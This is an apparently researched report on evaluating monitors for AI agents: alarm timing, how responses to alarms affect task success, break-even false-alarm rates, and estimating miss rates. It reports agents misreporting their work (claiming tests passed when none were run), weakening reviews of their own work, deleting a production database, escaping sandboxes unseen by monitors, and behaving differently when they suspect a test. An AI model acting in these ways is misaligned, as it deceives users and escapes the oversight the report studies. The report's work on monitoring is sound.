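Neither the alarm fraction nor the miss rate measures what happens after an alarm. At setting B, the invented company's monitor flags 14 harmful episodes and about 100 benign ones a day. If every alarm stops the agent, but half of the true alarms come after the damage, the company prevents the damage in seven harmful episodes and cuts short about 100 benign ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on when the alarms arrive, what they trigger and how the agent reacts.

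### What the alarm triggers

Some alarms only send a log to a reviewer. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed each run within 30 minutes of it ending. An alarm raised after a run ends can't disrupt the run or prevent harm during it, but it can help staff limit the damage, for instance by cancelling a stolen password.

Other alarms change the run by pausing the agent, blocking one action, sending a warning, undoing a step, restarting the task, handing it to a stronger model or stopping it altogether. The choice affects how much legitimate work the agent still finishes. Mou and colleagues found that ending a run when a guard detects a planted instruction noticeably reduces the share of legitimate tasks completed. Blocking the unsafe step and telling the agent why avoided most of that loss.

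*LEANGUARD* (2026) measured more precisely how blocking affects task success. Its guard checks each tool call against a formal version of a company's policy, so it targets forbidden actions rather than task failures. In tests with customer-service agents on tau2-bench, at least 33 forbidden calls took effect without the guard and none did with it. Task success was 72.7% without the guard, 70.9% when the guard explained each refusal, and 68.9% when it refused without explanation. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant. The effect on task success also varied by agent, from a gain of 4.4 points for a very small model to a loss of 6.5 points for a larger one.

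### Alarms that come in time

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing of alarms on harmful episodes. Language models wrote runs, based on 127 patterns of real incidents, in which a coding agent starts to do harm at a marked step. Runs averaged about 13 steps. The test used 108 harmful runs and 108 clean ones. An alarm counted as timely if it came on the first harmful step or within the next three. The fourth column is recall multiplied by the share of detections that were timely.

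| Monitor | Recall | Timely share of detections | Timely alarms, as a share of all harmful runs | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95% | 89% | 85% | 6% |
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 23% | 20% | 78% |
| Text patterns, with GPT-4.1-mini for unclear cases | 76% | 40% | 30% | 44% |
| 23 kinds of behavioural rule | 24% | 8% | 2% | 25% |

The text patterns caught 86% of harmful runs, but a monitor that flagged every run at a random step would have had about the same share of timely alarms (24%). On average, the patterns raised the alarm five steps before the harm began, because they matched harmless code. Felicia and colleagues argue that accuracy, recall and F1 can't reveal this problem. That is true in principle, but in this test the 78% false-alarm rate already shows it. Timing figures would be more useful for comparing two monitors with similar error rates.

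A window of three further steps is still too long for a harm like a deletion. Early alarms get no credit, although an overseer who stopped the agent at one would prevent the harm by luck. The overseer would also stop most of the clean runs the same way.

### The intervention paradox

Acting on an alarm can do damage even when the monitor predicts well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict at each step whether an agent would fail its task, rather than whether it would cause harm. On new tasks the monitor had an AUROC of 0.94. When its predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning that the action might lead to failure. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

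The table gives success rates on HotpotQA, where the agents usually succeed, and on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks where they usually fail. These results use the monitor's raw scores. Calibrating the scores changed the success rates by at most about two points.

| Agent | Monitor's AUROC | HotpotQA, no response | HotpotQA, undo | HotpotQA, warn | ALFWorld, no response | ALFWorld, undo | ALFWorld, warn |
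|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.98 | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.97 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.90 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

MiniMax's success rate on HotpotQA fell 26 points when the system undid the agent's actions. The monitor was least accurate on MiniMax, but that explains little of the loss. The system intervened almost as often with GLM (2.5 times per task) as with MiniMax (2.8), and GLM's success rate did not change. The two agents evidently reacted very differently to having their actions undone.

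In nearly all the spoiled runs, the agent would have given the right answer within its first two steps. One question was which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. Qwen had the answer at once, but the monitor raised an alarm, so the agent began a search. The search set off another alarm, and the agent used up its steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of HotpotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from 3% to 46%.

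Vasudev and colleagues sum up the trade in two rates. The rescue rate *r* is the share of failing runs that succeed with the response, and the disruption rate *d* is the share of successful runs that fail with it. If a share *p* of runs would fail, the response turns *pr* of all runs from failure into success and (1 − *p*)*d* from success into failure:

change in success = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

Setting this to zero gives *p*(*r* + *d*) = *d*, so the response helps only when

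*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time. The response turned 12% of the failing runs into successes and 56% of the successful runs into failures. The break-even failure rate was therefore 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. Since 89% is higher, the response should help, and on the full set of 202 tasks the warning raised the success rate by 2.8 points. If an agent with the same two rates failed only 40% of the time, the response would lower its success rate by about 29 points.

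The pilot's 56% disruption rate is a rough estimate because the agent failed 89% of the time, leaving few successes to disrupt. The reported rates are consistent with 16 successes in 150 runs, nine of which were disrupted. If so, the true disruption rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 77%, and the break-even rate from 73% to 87%.

Chance also inflates both rates, because the same agent can fail a task once and solve it the next time without a monitor. For Qwen on HotpotQA, picking the better of two runs would raise success from 57% to 68%. This suggests that the first run fails and the second succeeds on 11% of tasks, and that the reverse happens equally often. Comparing two sets of runs without a monitor would therefore show a "rescue" rate of about 26% and a "disruption" rate of about 19%. The two effects cancel out in the overall change in success, so the measured losses are still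 valid. But a break-even rate calculated from the inflated rates may be wrong for tasks with a different failure rate. An evaluator can measure the inflation by running the agent twice without the monitor.

The published counts behind some of these rates are also doubtful. For MiniMax, Vasudev and colleagues list 61 rescued runs and 62 spoiled ones across HotpotQA and GAIA, a test for general assistants. With those counts, MiniMax's success rate would hardly change, but it fell by at least 25 points on both benchmarks, so the success rates are better evidence than the counts.

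A better predictor would not have helped much. Undoing actions only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success on HotpotQA by 4 to 8 points, while choosing the better of two finished runs would have raised it by 7 to 11. Qwen succeeded in 57% of runs without intervention, 51% when the system followed the monitor, and 49% when it undid actions just as often but at random.

### One set of alarms, two responses

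In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) got much better results by changing the response to an alarm. Their monitor predicted whether a coding agent would fail to fix a software problem, and they set its threshold to flag about 25% of successful runs. In 500 runs by one agent, it raised 194 alarms, 114 of them on runs that would have failed. They then tried two kinds of restart. A cold restart discarded everything, while the other kind kept the abandoned run's code edits and let the new run inspect, apply or ignore them. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

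| Response | Failing runs rescued, of 114 | Good runs lost, of 80 | Change in success | Extra tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold restart | 23 | 22 | +0.2 points | 18% |
| Restart with the old edits available | 33 | 7 | +5.2 points | 44% |

Because the monitor, threshold and alarms were the same in both rows, both systems would be at the same point on a Molchan diagram. But the break-even failure rate was about 32% for the cold restart and 10% for the restart with edits, while the agent's actual failure rate was 33%.

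Wang and colleagues also tested a system that sends the agent corrections from a stronger model while it works. The corrections raised a weaker agent's success by 4.2 points but lowered a stronger agent's by 3.2 points. This fits the mixed reactions to warnings that Vasudev and colleagues saw.

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, separate the monitor's part of the result from the restart's. Let *s* be the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds in the remaining time. A failing run is rescued if the monitor flags it and the new attempt works, so *r* = (1 − *n*)*s*. A good run is lost if the monitor flags it and the new attempt fails, so *d* = *f*(1 − *s*). The change in success is then

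*p*(1 − *n*)*s* − (1 − *p*)*f*(1 − *s*)

Suppose half of all runs would fail if left alone, and the monitor misclassifies 10% of the failing runs and 10% of the successful ones. Its accuracy is 90% whether or not restarting the flagged runs helps. Restarting them lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if the new attempts never succeed, and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time.

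The formula assumes that a new attempt has the same chance of success whichever run it replaces. That is reasonable for repeated attempts at one task but not for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. In Wang and colleagues' test, cold restarts succeeded after 20% of the true alarms and 73% of the false ones, presumably because the good runs were mostly on easier problems. An evaluator should therefore measure *s* separately for each task, or at least for true and false alarms.

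Jain and Vedam also tried a simple rule on real coding problems. The rule restarted every unfinished run after 16 of its 30 calls to the model. It raised success by 2.3 points with one model, and all of that gain came from a single failing run. With a second model, which often needed more than 16 calls, it cut success by 42 points.

### How many false alarms a restart can bear

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used simulated robots to compare responses to an alarm from exactly the same moment, which is rarely possible with real robots. Two AI models controlled a robot arm that moved objects. An episode failed if the robot ran out of time, so the outcome measured was again task failure rather than harm.

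The researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 steps. They restored each saved state several times, with small random disturbances, and let the robot carry on. They then repeated this with a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, usually put down whatever it held, and drew back before continuing. They produced 128,340 of these runs from 1,562 original episodes. The recoverability horizon for each response, carrying on or recovering first, is the last saved moment at which its estimated success rate is at least 50%.

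In one main test, only 14 of 66 failed episodes contained any such moment if the robot simply carried on, compared with 33 if it used the scripted recovery. The median horizon was step 44 of 220 for carrying on and step 64 for the recovery. But in a test with a weakened robot, the same script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51. Whether an alarm is too late therefore depends on the response as well as the timing.

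Most alarms came after the horizon for carrying on. But an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, so lateness alone doesn't prove a monitor is bad. Other studies use easier definitions of "early". *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) counts an alarm on a robot as early if it comes before the quickest successful run of that task would have ended. On one set of tasks, its monitor flagged 48% of failures that early, but some of those failures may already have been unrecoverable.

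Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also worked out when it pays to stop the robot and reset it. They measured all costs in resets. If nobody intervenes, a failed episode runs to the time limit and then needs a reset anyway, so a true alarm saves only the remaining running time. A false alarm costs a reset and a whole new attempt. The two balance when the false-alarm rate equals

*f\** = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *n*) × *c*(*T* − *t*) / (Δ + *C*)

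The values below are for a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for some time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of episodes that fail | 13.7% |
| 1 − *n* | Share of failures flagged | 87.9% |
| *c* | Cost of one step of running time | 0.00103 resets |
| *T* | Length of a failed episode | 220 steps |
| *t* | Average step of the alarm in a failed episode | 133 |
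| Δ | One reset, minus the running time saved by cutting a good episode short | 0.944 resets |
| *C* | Average cost of completing a task if nobody intervenes | 0.297 resets |

The numerator, including recall, is 0.879 × 0.00103 × 87, or about 0.079 resets saved per failure. Dividing by 1.241 and multiplying by 0.159, the odds of failure, gives a break-even false-alarm rate of 1.01%. The monitor's threshold was meant to give 5% false alarms but gave 7.25%, so acting on its alarms made each completed task about 28% more expensive than leaving the robot alone. With the second robot model, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

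Even with an ideal detector that flagged every failure at the first step, acting on alarms would help in these two tests only if the false alarm rate stayed below 2.0% to 3.3%. A monitor can do better where failure is more common. Acting on alarms from a monitor that read the robot model's internal state worked better than doing nothing in three of six evaluations of weakened robots.

An evaluator using ordinary scores would have approved most of these monitors. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test condition, 61 of the 75 results on five measures of detection and timing were favourable. When the comparison was cost relative to never intervening, none of the 15 results was favourable. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated because every failed run lasted until the time limit, so run length alone was enough for a perfect AUROC. When the researchers restricted one test to the early part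 of each episode, the monitor's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.64.

### Equal risk, different best action

Molchan's rule for when to raise an alarm assumes that acting prevents the same loss in every harmful episode, which can be badly wrong. Suppose two runs each have an 82% chance of failing. A stronger agent could still finish the first, but nobody could finish the second. The best response is to hand the first to the stronger agent and abandon the second, but a monitor that scores both at 0.82 gives no basis for treating them differently.

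Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this matters on ALFWorld. They replayed runs to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. A success was worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, with small penalties for handing over and for each step. Regret is the average difference in value between the best action and the one chosen. They changed only what the model learned to predict, keeping the inputs, the type of model and the decision rule the same.

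| What the model learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail | 0.513 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 |
| Whether handing over will succeed | 0.124 |
| The value of handing over | 0.094 |
| The values of continuing and of handing over, as two scores | 0.069 |

Among runs with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was the best action in 46% and quitting in 48%. Better calibration can't separate the two groups, because it changes the scores without changing their order. In one test, calibration cut the average error in a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged.

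The expert in these comparisons was idealised, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert taking over. A system that handed over whenever failure looked likely did so in 48% of runs, and 37% of all runs succeeded. A system trained on the outcomes of each action handed over in 35% of runs, and 45% of all runs succeeded. When every run was handed over, 40% succeeded. The test didn't separate the effect of choosing better handovers from that of quitting at the right time, which may explain part of the gain.

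The gain also depends on having a response that works. It was smaller on a set of simulated science tasks and very small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only response was to have the same model check its answer. Learning how much a response helps requires trying it from many points in many runs, which is feasible in a simulator but hard in a live company system.

### When a missed episode does damage

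Measuring failures by lost running time, as in the robot tests, leaves out lasting damage, which matters for harmful agents. A failed robot episode wastes time and needs a reset, but the objects and the room are undamaged. By contrast, Felicia and colleagues point to an AI coding assistant that wiped a startup's production database in July 2025.

The break-even formula can include such damage. Let *H* be the damage from an episode that runs to its end, measured in resets, and suppose an alarm prevents all of it. Each true alarm then saves *c*(*T* − *t*) + *H*. The new attempt after a false alarm carries the same risk of damage as any other, which adds *pH*/(1 − *p*) to the denominator. With the other values from the robot example unchanged, the break-even false-alarm rate rises quickly as *H* grows.

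| Damage per failed episode, in resets | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.6 | 7.2% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 10 | 50% |

Damage equal to 0.6 of a reset would have been enough to justify the monitor's actual false-alarm rate of 7.25%. If only half of the alarms came in time to prevent the damage, the damage would have to equal about 1.3 resets. The finding that none of the robot monitors was worth acting on therefore depends on failures causing little damage.

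The rarer damage is, the more each damaging episode must cost to justify the same false-alarm rate. If 0.2% of episodes did damage, as in the invented deployment, each would have to cost about as much as 47 resets to justify this monitor's false-alarm rate. That is $470 if abandoning a run and starting again costs $10. A leaked customer database would cost far more than that, and a misplaced scratch file far less.

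Severe harm also doesn't justify every response. Anthropic aims Claude Code's monitor at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, and blocking only the flagged action limits the disruption from each false alarm. Less disruption raises the break-even rate, as does greater damage from the harmful action. But *LEANGUARD*'s results suggest that even blocking can reduce task success, so the evaluator still has to measure that loss.

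### What to report beside the curve

An evaluator who publishes an alarm fraction and a miss rate for a monitor that interrupts agents should add a few figures for each agent and each response:

- The share of harmful episodes in which the alarm came early enough for the response to prevent the harm, with the rule used to decide what "early enough" means.
- The change in task success when the system acts on alarms, with the rescue and disruption rates, and the same rates for two sets of runs without the monitor.
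- The actual false-alarm rate next to the break-even rate, with the costs assumed for a missed episode and a needless interruption.
- The results of never acting, acting at random moments equally often, and acting at a fixed step.

The simple comparisons in the last item matter because a monitor can beat one of them and still be useless. In the robot tests, a monitor with its scores reversed added less overhead than random alarms in all four conditions. On one robot model, a rule that stopped every episode still running at step 168 added 0.004 resets per completed task, while the monitor that checked for lack of movement added 0.084.

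A company can measure how much acting on alarms disrupts ordinary work by acting on them in a random half of its benign episodes and comparing the two halves. Measuring how much harm this prevents in the same way would mean letting real harm continue in half of the harmful episodes, so that test needs staged episodes in a sandbox, where any database the agent deletes is a copy.

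## Finding the misses after deployment

At setting B, reviewers at the invented company open about 114 episodes a day and find harm in 14 of them. Another six harmful episodes raise no alarm, so nobody reads them. The company's records therefore include only the 14 harmful episodes that the monitor caught. Recall calculated from those records is 100%, as it would be for any monitor that caught at least one harmful episode. If the agents did harm in 200 episodes a day and the monitor still caught 14, the records would look the same, but the miss rate would be 93%.

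Trends in the records are just as ambiguous. If true alarms fall from 14 a day to 7, the agents may be doing half as much harm, or the miss rate may have risen from 30% to 65%.

At large companies, people don't read most of the flagged episodes. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them, at most 0.0001% of agent activity. To estimate a miss rate, a company needs evidence other than its alarms, which can come from test episodes it knows to be harmful, samples of unflagged traffic, or reports from people who noticed the harm some other way.

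### What a clean test can show

Suppose an evaluator runs the monitor on 20 harmful test episodes and it catches them all. For *N* independent episodes, the 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which so clean a result would have only a 5% chance:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*)

| Harmful test episodes, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Misses per day in the invented deployment at that bound |
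|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.2 |

One miss in the test of 20 would raise the bound from 14% to 22%. Setting B, whose true miss rate is 30%, would typically miss six of the 20, giving a 95% interval of 12% to 54%. A test of that size is too small to distinguish B from C, which misses 15%.

The formula also assumes the episodes are independent. If an evaluator makes 300 test episodes by varying ten scenarios, and the monitor either catches or misses every version of a scenario, the test is only as informative as ten episodes. The upper bound is then 26% instead of 1%.

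### Wrong labels

Label errors in a test set can matter more than its size. METR's MALT collection includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed benign but nobody had reviewed by hand. METR expects about 6% of those labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong. A perfect monitor would flag only those mislabeled runs, and an evaluator who trusted the labels would record a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

If a share *e* of the supposedly benign runs are really harmful,

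apparent false-alarm rate = (1 − *e*) × *f* + *e* × (1 − *n*)

For setting B and an *e* of 6%, this gives 5.1%, so a monitor that meets a 1% budget would seem to exceed it fivefold. With a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of these runs, the monitor would flag 82 of them. Even if all 82 were harmful, it would miss more than 400 other harmful runs, a miss rate of at least 83%.

The error is much smaller in ordinary traffic if harm is rare. If the company treats a day's episodes as benign without checking them, and 0.2% are harmful, the false-alarm rate of setting B appears to be 1.14% instead of 1%.

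When checking a test set for harmful runs mislabelled as benign, the evaluator needs to reread a random sample of the runs the monitor didn't flag, as well as those it did. Rereading only the flagged runs corrects the false-alarm rate but inflates recall. Suppose a test set has 100 known harmful runs, of which the monitor catches 70, and another 490 harmful runs mislabelled as benign, of which it flags 343. After rereading only the flagged runs, the evaluator counts 443 harmful runs and 413 catches, a recall of 93%, when the true recall is 70%. The other 147 mislabelled runs still count as benign because nobody reread them.

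### Reading what the monitor let through

Reviewers can also find misses in live traffic by reading a random sample of the episodes that raised no alarm. At setting B, about 9,886 episodes a day raise no alarm, and six of them are harmful. A reviewer who reads 100 of these episodes each day finds 0.06 misses a day on average, or one about every 16 days. At $10 a read, each miss found costs about $16,500.

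Finding no misses for a while is therefore weak evidence that misses are rare. A month of audits covers 3,000 episodes, and at setting B there is a 16% chance that they contain no misses. If they contain none, the 95% upper bound on the share of unflagged episodes that are harmful is still 0.1%, or almost ten misses a day. With 14 catches a day, that bound corresponds to a miss rate of 41%.

A full year of audits would usually find about 22 misses, which would put the miss rate between roughly 21% and 39%. But the audits would cost $365,000, and by then the company would probably have changed its agent or monitor several times.

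Reviewers' errors also distort the estimate. If they recognise only 85% of harmful episodes, the audit undercounts misses by at least 15%, and probably by more, since an episode that got past the monitor may also be hard for a person to recognise. A reviewer who mistakes one benign episode in a hundred for a harmful one will report about 16 false discoveries for every real one, so someone else should check each discovery before it enters the estimate. METR also suspects that no reader could detect some kinds of deliberate underperformance from a transcript.

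### Reading more where misses are likely

*Needle in a Haystack* (2020), a paper on evaluating classifiers when one class is extremely rare, explains that purely random sampling wastes effort in such cases. It instead favours sampling the items whose labels are likely to be most informative. For a monitor, many of those are episodes that scored just below the threshold.

The hypothetical monitor's settings divide its unflagged traffic into three bands. The last two columns show one way to split 100 reads a day across these bands that makes the estimate nearly as precise as possible.

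| Suspicion score | Unflagged episodes per day | Harmful ones among them | Episodes read per day | Episodes that each read represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the thresholds of B and C | 402 | 3 | 18 | 22 |
| Between the thresholds of C and D | 3,445 | 2.2 | 46 | 75 |
| Below D's threshold | 6,039 | 0.8 | 36 | 168 |

Reviewers now find a miss about every six days instead of every 16. Because they read a larger share of the top band, each miss found there must count for less. Suppose that in 60 days they find eight misses in the top band, two in the middle and none at the bottom. The estimate is (8 × 402/18 + 2 × 3,445/46) / 60, or about 5.5 misses a day. With 14 catches a day, that is a miss rate of 28%, close to the true 30%. Without the weights, the estimate from ten misses in 6,000 reads would be more than 16 misses a day, a miss rate of 54%.

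The improvement in precision is modest, since the 100 weighted reads give an estimate about as precise as 160 random ones would. If even more reads went to the top band, with 50 there, 35 in the middle and 15 at the bottom, reviewers would find more misses, one every two or three days, but the estimate would be hardly more precise than one from random reads. Most of the remaining uncertainty lies in the two lower bands, which hold half of the misses and would get only half of the reads. Reading near the threshold gives a team more examples for improving its monitor, but estimating the miss rate requires reading many episodes that look harmless.

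The bottom band also matters because a monitor may give very low scores to a whole class of harm. Finding one miss there in a month of audits would add 5.6 misses a day to the estimate, roughly doubling it. This makes the estimate noisy, but skipping the band would leave those misses completely hidden.

The company doesn't know in advance how many misses each band contains. The method in *Needle in a Haystack* handles this by labelling in batches and using the results so far to choose the next batch. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) compares two ways of drawing a sample to label. In importance sampling, the evaluator makes repeated weighted draws, which can pick the same item twice. In Poisson sampling, the evaluator decides separately whether to include each item, with a probability that depends on the item. Poisson sampling did better in theory and in the paper's experiments.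 One sample can also be used to estimate several measures, so reads chosen to estimate recall can help estimate precision too.

### Incident reports and planted cases

Users, engineers and outside victims also notice harm, and the company can check whether the monitor had flagged it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used this method to estimate the miss rate of a monitor that detects cheating, testing it on examples that staff had found by hand. AISI still describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

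Such checks overstate the monitor's recall, because harm that people notice tends to be obvious. Suppose users of the invented company's agents report 30 harmful episodes in a month, and the monitor had flagged 27. Its recall is 90% on reported harm but still 70% on all 600 harmful episodes that month. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, discusses a similar case, in which OpenAI's monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that outsiders learn little from this if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

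Some misses are found months later and partly by accident. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Staff found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts with the help of AI agents. The search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, which staff noticed only in August while gathering material for METR. One of these transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January.

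Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding four out of four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%, by the formula for a clean test. Anthropic also knew what those four incidents looked like before it designed the search.

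Anthropic then tested its current monitors on the three incidents it had studied closely. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifier in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. A new kind of monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed one, the incident that worried Anthropic most. These incidents make excellent test cases because they really happened, but three are far too few to estimate a miss rate.

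A company that wants more cases can add staged harmful episodes to the monitor's normal traffic without telling the reviewers. Unlike an ordinary test set, these planted cases can test the whole chain from monitor to reviewer. If the monitor flags 90% of them, later filters pass on 60% of those, and reviewers recognise 85% of what reaches them, only 46% of the planted cases are caught. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks but not how many of those get through the later filters to a person. GovAI recommends that companies publish that share, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. These figures are informative only if the staged attacks resemble real ones.

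### Two kinds of misconduct in 8,600 real sessions

Evaluators can search real work instead of staging anything. In 2026, researchers looked for two kinds of misconduct in about 8,600 coding-agent sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from their own use of agents. One was "overselling", when an agent gave the user a better picture of its work than the evidence supported, for example by reporting that tests had passed when it had never run them. The other was when an agent weakened a review or check of its own work without the user's permission. An overseer would want to catch both, so the study measured harmful conduct rather than failure to finish a task.

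A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged every session against detailed written rules. It decided whether the behaviour was present, whether that decision was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code reaching live systems, or if the misconduct was flagrant. To refine the rules, the researchers ran the judge on 100 random sessions, checked some of the cases it called severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set they had labelled by hand. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it.

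Severe overselling was found in 1.8% of sessions and severely weakened review in 1.9%. Each rate is about nine times the rate of harm in the invented deployment. If 2% of the company's episodes were harmful, setting B would miss 60 a day, and reading 100 random episodes a day would find a missed one about every 39 hours instead of every 16 days. Random audits are therefore much more practical for finding common misconduct than rare disasters.

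The checks on the judge mostly guarded against false alarms. The second model reread only the cases that the judge had called severe, so it couldn't discover any that the judge had overlooked. The 100 random sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each kind, too few to measure a miss rate. With known error rates for the judge, the true prevalence would be

*p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (1 − *n* − *f*)

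If the judge made no false alarms but missed half of the severe cases, the true rate would be 3.8%, twice the 1.9% it flagged. If it missed 30% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other sessions, the true rate would be 1.3%.

The researchers may have missed some cases. They found it hard to detect misconduct by omission, such as calling work ready without starting a required review, because the judge had to check the whole transcript for something that wasn't there. They also labelled a case severe only if the transcript alone proved it.

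The rate for weakened review may not apply elsewhere either. Many sessions had no review process to weaken, and almost half of the severe cases came from one user whose projects had unusually explicit review rules. A company with stricter rules might see a higher rate from the same agent.

### When a test doesn't resemble the deployment

Real sessions contain too few examples of the worst harms, so evaluators still have to stage them, and staged harm may be easier to spot. METR warns that the misbehaviour it instructed agents to produce is often obvious and that agents could sometimes be subtler. Claude often mentioned in its reasoning that it had been told to sabotage the task, so METR had another model edit out those remarks. The choice of staged cases can also greatly change the measured miss rate. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues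 (2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how they had produced the harmful transcripts.

The agent may also recognise the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of new models before release. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

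A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more relevant figure, from automated audits of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal states and found evidence in 43% of the transcripts that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The share was 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema argues that Anthropic's report gives little or no idea of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

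If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will understate how common harm is, and any precision or workload calculated from that prevalence will be wrong. The miss rate could be wrong in either direction, because it depends on what the remaining harmful episodes look like. An agent that thinks nothing is real might do harm openly, which would make the monitor look better than it is. Anthropic ran into this problem when it recreated one of its incidents in a simulation. Two newer models took seriously harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for the model in the original incident. Whenever the newer models did so, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

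AISI's report also gives evidence that a miss rate measured on one agent can be badly wrong for the next. In one experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, according to 凤凰网科技. The figure was below 15% for models that AISI had tested earlier and 32% for a newer model from an undisclosed developer.

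The 45% is a share of all escape attempts, including those that failed, so the monitor's miss rate for successful escapes could be higher. It also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. About 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so the released model might refuse more often. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

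*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. A company that adopts a new agent should therefore measure the miss rate again, even if the false-alarm rate hasn't changed.

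Harm in activity that a monitor never reads counts as missed, so if setting B's monitor covered only 90% of harmful episodes, its real miss rate would be 37% instead of 30%. GovAI asks companies to publish the share of output they monitor for each type of deployment. That share can change quickly. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company recently expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to cover most other internal use of its frontier agents.
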